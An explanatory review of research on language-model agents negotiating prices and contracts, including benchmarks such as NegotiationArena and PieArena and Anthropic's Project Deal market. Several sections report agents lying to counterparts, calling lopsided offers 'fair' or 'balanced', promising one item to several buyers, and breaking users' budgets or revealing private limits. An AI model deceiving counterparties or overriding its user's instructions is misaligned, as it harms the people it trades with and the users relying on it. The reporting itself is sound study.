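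These pairings can't test the same-series claim because no two of the four models share a developer. But in the goods-swapping game, where models played copies of themselves, models from the same developer responded differently to full information. It reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum and raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. It also raised total gains for Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 but lowered them for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The models whose total gains fell made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total.

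These results come from bargaining over two goods, where the other side's ranking was usually enough information to find a good swap. With ten goods, full information increased the total gains for nine of the ten models. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might change how they use the information.

Exact values helped most when a mediator had them. In another version of the swapping game, a third copy of the model acted as mediator and proposed a trade, which both sides could accept or reject. All four models in this version came close to the largest possible gain when the mediator knew the exact values. The two sides did better with only the rankings when they negotiated directly in the same markets.

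## How much does a weaker model lose to a stronger one?

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues matched three weak models with a strong one. The weak models received 7% to 14% less than the strong one when selling and paid 1% to 2% more when buying. Newer models have since replaced all four. Later tests still show large differences in bargaining skill, but use other measures.

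### What exploitation can mean

Researchers often say that a stronger model "exploits" a weaker one, but they use the word for several different outcomes. In the bicycle sale, the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100. A seller that gets $95 takes most of the $40 surplus, but the buyer still gains $5. A seller that gets $105 leaves the buyer with a $5 loss. A seller that invents a rival offer misleads the buyer, whatever price they agree on. Prices and limits show whether the split was uneven or the buyer lost money, but finding a false claim requires reading the messages.

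Misleading the other side doesn't always earn a better price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the honesty of bargainers that knew both sides' limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full candor. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level defined as misleading but technically true. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The bargainers that knew both limits still got the smaller share.

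### The first matches between models

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a set of three bargaining games, and played GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-2 and Claude-2.1 against one another. In the price game, the seller's limit was 40 and the buyer's was 60. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average, which gave it about 95% of the surplus. The four models did about equally well as sellers. Some of GPT-3.5's weakness came from misunderstanding the game. In 20% of its price games, it mistook its production cost of 40 for the price it was supposed to get.

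A second 2024 study, *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues), ranked the two OpenAI models in the opposite order. It matched five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere in games such as agreeing on a rental contract. GPT-3.5 did best overall, and GPT-4 came near the bottom in many categories. In single-issue games where the two sides had directly opposed interests, GPT-3.5 took 61% of the payoff in the deals it closed and GPT-4 took 46%. But only about half of those games ended in agreement, and GPT-4 played fewer of them because it was expensive to run.

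Neither study showed what a weak model might cost its user in a real purchase, which is what Zhu and colleagues tried to estimate.

### Cars, electronics and houses

Zhu and colleagues collected 100 real products, spanning motor vehicles, electronic devices and real estate. They took the retail prices from public sources and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs. A Toyota Camry, for instance, had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The buyer and seller both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

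The buyer's budget served as its reservation price and the wholesale cost as the seller's. Each product came with five budgets, two of which left no profitable deal:

| Budget | How it was set | For the Camry | Could both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of retail | $32,394 | Yes |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995 | Yes |
| Middle | Halfway between cost and retail | $24,296 | Yes |
| Wholesale | Seller's cost | $21,596 | No, at best both break even |
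| Low | 80% of the seller's cost | $17,277 | No |

The nine models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each bought from and sold to all nine, including itself. Every pairing negotiated over 50 of the products at all five budgets, for up to 30 rounds.

The main measure was the price reduction rate, the discount from the retail price:

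rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

If the Camry sells for $24,995, the buyer has saved $2,000 and the rate is 7.4%. The rate is a share of the retail price, not of the surplus. The seller would have made $5,399 at the retail price, so the discount costs it 37% of its profit.

### The best prices did not bring the most profit

o3 got the best prices in both roles, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while GPT-3.5 got the worst. Total profit produced a different ranking. As sellers, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much. o3 was not among the leaders because it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4o-mini had the same problem, with the highest margin per sale but few sales. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins.

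These totals sum dollars across all products, so a few houses could outweigh all of the electronics. o3 had a low deal rate here, even though it closed the most deals in the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran. The prompt in that tournament included expert bargaining advice, while Zhu and colleagues only told their models to use effective strategies. o3 may have needed that advice to combine high prices with a high deal rate, although the two experiments also differed in their products and rules.

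### What a weak model cost its user

To put a price on weakness, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that all seven of these pairings completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Average price compared with R1 against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
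| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The 14.1% is a fall in the price the seller receives, although the paper describes it as lost profit and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) repeats this. The fall in profit would be much larger. At these average discounts, DeepSeek-R1 would sell the Camry to a copy of itself for $25,346, and GPT-3.5 would sell it to DeepSeek-R1 for $22,311. After subtracting the car's cost, the seller's profit would drop from $3,750 to $715, about 81%.

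The buyers' losses look small partly because the available discounts were small. Even DeepSeek-R1 got only 6.1% off when it bought from a copy of itself, so a weak buyer that paid full retail price would have done only slightly worse. GPT-3.5 lost about half of the available discount, or roughly $840 on the Camry.

### Does the seller's model matter more than the buyer's?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the choice of seller model matters more than the choice of buyer model. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

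Later matches show the same pattern, but the difference is much smaller. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, changing the seller moved the buyer's surplus share by 25 to 30 points, depending on the buyer, and changing the buyer moved it by 20 to 29. Among the three flagship models that Liang and Xu tested, the ranges were 25 to 32 points for the seller and 18 to 25 for the buyer. In NegotiationArena, however, the models performed differently as buyers but about equally well as sellers.

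The rules of Zhu and colleagues' experiment may explain why the gap was so wide. The software took the current price from the seller's messages, and only the buyer's reply could close the deal. The buyer also didn't know the seller's cost, so the final price depended heavily on how far the seller would lower its price.

### Larger models in the same family

To vary size while keeping the developer and generation the same, Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The six bargained with one another and with DeepSeek-R1, as both buyers and sellers. In both tests, larger versions generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. In the table above, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the buyer's discount from 3.1% to 5.1% and cut the seller's from 13.1% to 11.3%.

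Size predicted bargaining performance less well across model families. Zhu and colleagues combined each model's discounts and profit into a single bargaining score. The score's correlation with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, but its correlation with the number of parameters was only 0.53. GPT-3.5 is a large model from an older generation. Some developers don't publish their models' sizes, so some of the size data is guesswork.

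The advantage of a larger model over a smaller one from the same family also appears in newer models. GPT-5.2 took more than GPT-5-mini in both roles when Liang and Xu paired them. But training a model to bargain can matter more than its size. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way captured more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort.

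### Breaking the user's limits

Some models agreed to prices that their instructions prohibited. In one case that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer had $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the buyer's agent bought it for $900. The table gives the percentage of each model's negotiations in that role that failed in this way.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
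| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The averages don't show how much the budget mattered. No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so Qwen2.5-7B must have overspent in about 20% of its negotiations at the three lower budgets. As a seller, it sold below cost in almost 18.5% of negotiations with buyers on the lowest budget. Even o4-mini sometimes sold below cost at that budget, though it never did at the other four.

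The three weakest bargainers overspent most, but among the rest, the models that got better prices weren't better at staying within budget. o3 and o4-mini, for example, went over budget several times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.67 between bargaining skill and a combined index of failures, but they calculated it from only six models, too few to rule out chance. Losses also depended on the opponent. In the five-model tournament, nearly all of the sellers' losses came in negotiations with o3.

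GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models also sometimes paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had the high budget. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the overpaying buyer had often told the seller its budget when asked, despite instructions to keep it private. The seller then quoted a price near that figure, and the buyer accepted.

Buyers with more money also tended to accept the first price within their budget. Average discounts were nearly 9 points higher at the most favorable budget level than at the least favorable one. Some of this gap may come from the design, because a buyer that keeps to the middle budget for the Camry can't buy it without a discount of at least 10%.

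Weak buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, also tended to haggle until the 30 rounds ran out. They kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, instead of ending the negotiation. This wasted computing time but harmed the user less than a bad purchase would have.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran the NegotiationArena games with six newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the price game, only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to gain more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles and GPT-4.1 bargained much better, although the two had similar scores on general benchmarks. That is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict bargaining skill as well as the correlation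 of 0.93 suggests.

In another game, one player has $100 to divide, and neither player gets anything unless they agree on a split. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83 when it made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini. In the 2024 matches, no first player averaged more than $71 against any opponent. Going first is an advantage, so the $83 doesn't reflect skill alone, but there is no sign that the newer models had become more evenly matched.

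The 18 models in *E-Commerce Bench* are newer still, but they bargained with simulated suppliers, not with one another. A model that accepted a supplier's opening quote would have kept 50% of the bargaining range. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, kept 59.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81.1%, so haggling gained Opus about three times as much as it gained Kimi. This shows that Opus bargains better, but not how much Kimi would lose in a negotiation with it. In Project Deal, a market Anthropic ran for its employees, stronger Claude agents sold for more and bought for less than weaker ones, which is better evidence of a direct loss.

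Newer models can still misjudge their own limits, even when their opponent is no stronger. Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5, bargaining with a copy of itself, tried to accept a loss-making offer in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew only its own limit. The rate fell to 5.6% when the prompt also revealed whether any price would benefit both sides, and to zero when the prompt revealed both limits.

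False promises also remain common. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which models trade for individual users. Seller misconduct, such as overstating an item's condition, affected 14% of the tested buyers' completed purchases in one version of the test and 19% in a second. In 161 of the 170 affected purchases in the second version, the seller had promised the same item to someone else. All five tested models attempted this more often when the prompt added sales targets and deadlines.

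A model that checks the other side's claims can limit its losses. Erdogan and colleagues describe an exchange of goods in which GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced", although the offer would have raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other model objected, and the two settled on a more even split.

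## Do the results hold when there is more to settle than one price?

How well a model haggles over a price only weakly predicts how well it negotiates contracts with several terms. In a 2026 comparison of 13 models, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast ranked in the top four at both, but the best model at contracts ranked eleventh at price haggling. Negotiating a contract also requires skill at finding exchanges that enlarge the surplus, which price haggling does not.

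### How a second term enlarges the surplus

A second term can change the size of the surplus, as the quantity did in Liang and Xu's supply contracts. Suppose the $60 and $100 limits in the bicycle sale apply to a bicycle with worn brakes. Fitting new brakes would cost the seller $10 and be worth $30 to the buyer.

| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
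| $80, old brakes | $20 | $20 | $40 | 50% |
| $88, old brakes | $28 | $12 | $40 | 70% |
| $80, new brakes | $10 | $50 | $60 | 17% |
| $100, new brakes | $30 | $30 | $60 | 50% |

In the last deal, compared with the first, the seller does $10 of work for $20 more in price, and both sides end up $10 better off. Each gives up something it values less than the other does. They can find this deal only if one of them brings up the brakes and learns roughly how much the other values them.

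Surplus share is also a weaker measure of success when there are several terms to settle. The seller earns more from half of a $60 surplus than from 70% of a $40 one, so a test has to measure the size of the surplus as well as how it is divided.

### Business-school cases for language models

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Two are job offers, in which a recruiter and a candidate settle the salary, bonus, start date, location, assignment and benefits. In a third, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus due only if regulators approve the product.

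The bonus can enlarge the surplus because the inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm. In a hypothetical example where the inventor puts the chance of approval at 60% and the firm puts it at 20%, a $100,000 bonus is worth $60,000 to the inventor, but the firm expects it to cost only $20,000.

In two more cases, the two sides bargain over a single price. In the last case, no deal is possible, because the buyer of a site insists on using it freely and the seller insists on keeping its current use. In every case, the two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and each knows only its own payoffs.

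The researchers started with 326 chat models and removed 94 that did not respond reliably. Of the other 232 models, 83 failed to walk away from the impossible site purchase in all six attempts. Only 20 of the remaining 149 completed all six job-offer negotiations with matching terms, no broken constraints and a gain for both sides. After dropping unstable models and near-duplicates and adding some newer models, the researchers had 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Baidu. The ranking therefore compares unusually competent models.

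The study produced more than 25,000 negotiations between models, but the ranking uses about 5,600 of them. In each of three cases (a job offer, the license and a contractor's price quote), every pair of different models met six times in each role. The models then repeated all of these matches with a planning aid.

### Which models led

To rank the models, Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimated a skill score, θ, for each one from all its matches at once. The expected share of model A against model B is

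share = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = θ_A − θ_B + an adjustment for who speaks first + an adjustment for role.

Two equally skilled models split the surplus evenly if neither has an advantage from its role or from speaking first. In the price case, GPT-5's score was 0.46 above Gemini-2.5-Flash's, which corresponds to a 61% share of the surplus for GPT-5. The adjustments for role and speaking order serve the same purpose as having the models swap roles. They also show that speaking first in the price case was a slight disadvantage, with the first speaker getting about 46% when the models were equally skilled. This differs from the studies in which opening was an advantage, perhaps because the first message here did not have to name a price.

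The table gives each model's rank without the planning aid. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

| Model | Job offer | License | Job offer and license combined | Price only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
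| Gemini-3-Pro | 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 12 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| o4-mini-high | 13 | 13 | 13 | 8 |

With all three cases pooled, GPT-5 came first and Grok 4.1 Fast second. Many neighboring ranks are too close to separate, but the largest shifts between the price case and the two contract cases are real. Claude Opus 4.5 took 44.7% of the surplus in the price case and 58.9% in the contract cases.

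The rank correlation between the combined contract ranking and the price ranking is only 0.33, where 1 would mean an identical order. The rankings for the job offer and the license agree even less with each other, at 0.22, although both have several terms. Results therefore seem to depend on the particular case at least as much as on the number of terms, but the study can't separate the two effects because the ranking includes only one price case.

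Other contract benchmarks also call for caution. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who tried to reproduce an earlier benchmark in which models negotiate several terms, and who found its ranking of models less objective than it first appeared.

The general advantage of stronger models carries over to more complex negotiations more consistently than the ranking of individual models does. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties or allocated a public budget. More capable models produced larger joint gains and took more from weaker opponents. Differences in capability mattered least in the treaty game. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably improve their results.

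### Enlarging the surplus and claiming it

To measure how well models enlarge the surplus, Zhu, Cui and colleagues had each one negotiate the second job offer with a copy of itself. They compared the results with those of 23 pairs of MBA students, who averaged 87.4% of the largest possible surplus. GPT-5 (96.0%), Gemini-3-Pro (95.3%) and Grok 4 (94.3%) did better than the students. Six models did worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%), even though it was the best model at claiming a share of a contract's value.

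Before each message, the planning aid has a model summarize the offers and the other side's apparent priorities, then write a plan for the round. With this aid, no model did significantly worse than the students. Opus rose to 90.3% and Grok 3 rose from 85.4% to 96.2%, while GPT-5, already near the maximum, barely changed.

Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in the 68 of 89 sessions that the researchers analyzed. The students were always the sellers, though, so the roles may explain some of GPT-5's lead. In the 40 of 55 job-offer sessions analyzed, where roles were assigned at random, the students took 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. The students had just been coached on negotiating several issues, and GPT-5 had its planning aid.

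### Lies, arithmetic and formatting

The models' behavior varied more than their shares did. The researchers had a separate model count false statements and rate each side's reputation from 0 to 1, without telling it which models were negotiating. They checked its judgments against those of other models and people. The accuracy column shows how often each model correctly calculated the value of a contract with several terms.

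| Model | Lies per 100 messages | Accuracy | Final terms in the required format | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 0.641 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 100% | 100% | 0.644 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 39.9 | 94.6% | 98.8% | 0.637 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 83.0% | 68.3% | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 80.0% | 61.9% | 0.618 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 93.5% | 100% | 0.612 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 80.0% | 99.8% | 0.605 |
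| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 15.3% | 100% | 0.591 |

The two Claude models mostly failed on format because they added explanations to terms that were otherwise correct. The extra text makes the contract harder for software to read, but it isn't a bargaining error.

Most models lied more when they were negotiating only a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23.3 lies per 100 messages in the contract cases to 50.4 in the price case, and o4-mini-high went from 6.4 to 46.8. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that a claim about costs or rival quotes is hard to check when the price is the only term. Gemini-3-Pro lied less in the price case, dropping from 47.9 to 24.0.

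Lying was associated with slightly better terms, though the estimates don't show that it caused them. In the contract cases, when a model's lie rate relative to its opponent's was one standard deviation higher, it got 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. A reputation one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.8 points less. These estimates control for which models were bargaining, so they don't explain why one model outranks another.

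Accuracy had no measurable link to a model's share of the surplus, but the least accurate models accepted loss-making deals more often. ERNIE 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 were the only models that got most of their calculations wrong, and the only ones that accepted such deals more than 1% of the time, at rates between 2% and 5%. GPT-4.1's calculations were right 5.4% of the time.

### Knowing what the other side wants

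Good exchanges depend on knowing the other side's priorities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does better when it knows them, using a car sale with ten terms, including the price, delivery date, trade-in value, warranty and color. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both sides. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random and gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to one side, both or neither. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

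The scores below cover completed deals. They run from 0, which is no better than walking away, to 1, which is the best possible contract for the side being scored.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

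When only the seller had the information, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped it. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's score similarly rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by 0.016. With Qwen, more negotiations also failed. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's average is almost unchanged, at 0.56 instead of 0.57, and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

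Buyers who were given a list of the seller's priorities did take note of it. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of what they wrote about those priorities in their private reasoning was correct. This partly measures reading, since the list was in their prompt, but models without the list also guessed better than chance.

Sellers used this knowledge poorly. They moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, usually without gaining on their own top priorities in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different car models or interiors, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, within $1,000 on average. In the bicycle example, a seller doing this would fit the brakes and still charge $80.

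The final price depended little on how much either side cared about price. In 123 sedan sales, it followed the first price proposed much more closely. This fits the anchoring found in single-price haggling, but it is a correlation and concerns only one of the ten terms.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to write down something to concede and something to demand before every offer. The deals came no closer to the best possible exchanges, and among informed pairs the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the two sides made sensible proposals that didn't build on each other. The buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering accessories and asking for the allowance to go back to $5,000.

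The prompt may explain some of the sellers' generosity. It told every model that reaching a deal was important and that almost any deal was better than none, although it also told informed models to treat the other side's priorities as leverage. But buyers had the same prompt, and Qwen's buyers still held back what the seller wanted. DeepSeek's buyers were more accommodating, so only the sellers' generosity was common to both developers' models.

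### Trading chips in groups of three

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared models with people and with a program built for the task. Three players each start with ten chips of two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colors. If one player values blue at 20 cents and another values it at 90, the first gains 30 cents by trading a blue chip for the second's green one, and the second gains 40.

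Players take turns proposing a trade, three times each, and the other two accept or decline without discussion. The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games and each kept their gains from one game as a bonus. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the program, a Bayesian agent, then played from the same starting positions. The program estimates how likely each possible set of values is for the other players, proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and updates its estimates after every response.

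The first column below covers all three versions of the game. The other two cover accepted trades in the version with three colors.

| Players | Share of the possible total gain | Proposer's average gain | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
| People | 54–69% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

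The Bayesian agents made demanding proposals that others often rejected, but they still achieved the largest total. The models offered more chips than they requested and usually accepted each other's proposals. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested, and they rejected each other's proposals more often. In the version with two colors, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals, although its prompt prohibited proposing losing trades.

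With three colors, groups of GPT-4o players reached 62% of the possible gain and human groups reached 59%. Generosity does not reduce a group's total gain, because whatever the proposer gives up goes to another member. A generous player would lose a lot to a demanding opponent, but the experiment did not measure that loss because every group contained only one kind of player. Both models date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

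## What happens when many agents trade in one market?

When Anthropic set up a second-hand market among its employees, a weaker model cost its users about $2.50 per deal, on goods that sold for $20 on average. A market should protect people whose agents bargain badly, because a buyer who gets a poor price from one seller can try another. Experiments at Microsoft suggest that this protection may be weak because models often accept the first offer they receive, so they benefit little from having alternatives. Neither company matched one developer's buyers with another developer's sellers, so their results can't show which developer's models bargain better in a market.

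### What a rival offer is worth

In the bicycle sale, the seller will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. Suppose a second seller offers an identical bicycle for $75. The buyer then has no reason to pay the first seller more than that, so the first seller can gain at most $15 instead of $40, however well it bargains. Economists call the buyer's alternative an outside option. Sellers can have one too. If another buyer offers $90, the seller can refuse anything less.

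An outside option helps only an agent that uses it. The buyer's agent has to find the second seller, ask for a price, check that the bicycle is what its user wants and keep the first seller waiting. If it accepts $95 before the second offer arrives, it gains nothing from the second seller. Negotiations between two models don't test these skills. Even in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, which had three buyers and three sellers, software paired the buyers with the sellers.

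### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes the results. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and its owner later received a gift card for $100 plus the value of any sales, minus the cost of any purchases.

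The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the messaging service the company used. Software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language and never consulted their owners.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of having Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, as their agent instead. People honored the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't know which version would count until the end. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. People then handed over the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

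The table compares Opus with Haiku. Both models come from Anthropic, so the experiment measures the effect of capability among one developer's models. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
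| Price of the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

These differences are sizable given that the average price was $20.05 and the median was $12. Because they add up, an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get about $5.13 more for an item than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, or a quarter of the average price. When both sides had Opus, the two advantages nearly canceled out.

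The same buyer paid $65 for one person's folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35, while Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Some of the ruby's higher price therefore came from competition between buyers, which can't happen when only two models bargain.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap exaggerates the effect of the buyer's model because the two groups of sales included different items. For the same item, the estimated difference is $2.45. Even that figure may overstate how much better Opus haggled, since Opus agents may have found better opportunities. Users benefit from finding a good buyer as much as from negotiating a good price, so this distinction matters more to researchers.

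The two extra deals per user are a large advantage, because the average person took part in fewer than six deals in each market. But Haiku users would probably have made some of those deals otherwise, since an item that one agent buys is no longer available to the others. Upgrading everyone to Opus would therefore probably not have given each person two more deals. Of the 782 deals in the four markets, 186 came from the all-Opus market, the only one that counted, while the other three averaged slightly more, at 199 each.

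The market did not noticeably reduce how much people lost by having a weaker agent. Haiku's disadvantage was about 13% of the average price when selling and 12% when buying. In Zhu and colleagues' two-party matches, weak sellers lost at most about the same share and weak buyers lost far less, although the models and goods were different. One likely reason is that many second-hand items have only one seller. A buyer who wants a particular ruby can't get it elsewhere, so the only alternative to a deal is to go without. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive.

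Asking for a tough agent didn't help much. Some participants wanted their agent to be friendly to colleagues, while others told it to start with very low bids. Sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for that, their advantage was about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions.

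### Do users notice a worse agent?

Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets before revealing which one was real or how they differed. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. On another seven-point scale, Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals than Haiku users, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

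Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realize they are losing out.

The survey is too small to establish that. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate preference could easily have gone undetected. Also, if the two ends of the fairness scale stand for the seller and the buyer, Haiku users who sold too cheaply and those who overpaid would push the average in opposite directions, and it could stay at 4 even if everyone noticed.

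People would probably not notice, though, because a Haiku user loses about $2.50 on each of five deals, or $13 in total, spread over items with no fixed price. The sets also contained different goods, so someone might reasonably prefer the set in which the agent overpaid for something they really wanted. Outside an experiment, a person who gets $38 for a bicycle never learns that another agent would have sold it for $65. Most participants said they would use such a service again, and 46% would pay for it.

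### Trading books in six offices

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to one another and haggled on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agent represented its owner's taste.

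The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent that misjudges almost four in ten pairs will often try to get the wrong book, even if it bargains well. The company found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how they traded. In Project Deal, the same weakness led one agent to buy its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

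The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. This evidence is stronger than Project Deal's because the researchers themselves changed the instructions. Anthropic calls the experiment "a miniature market of Claudes", so models from different developers did not compete in it.

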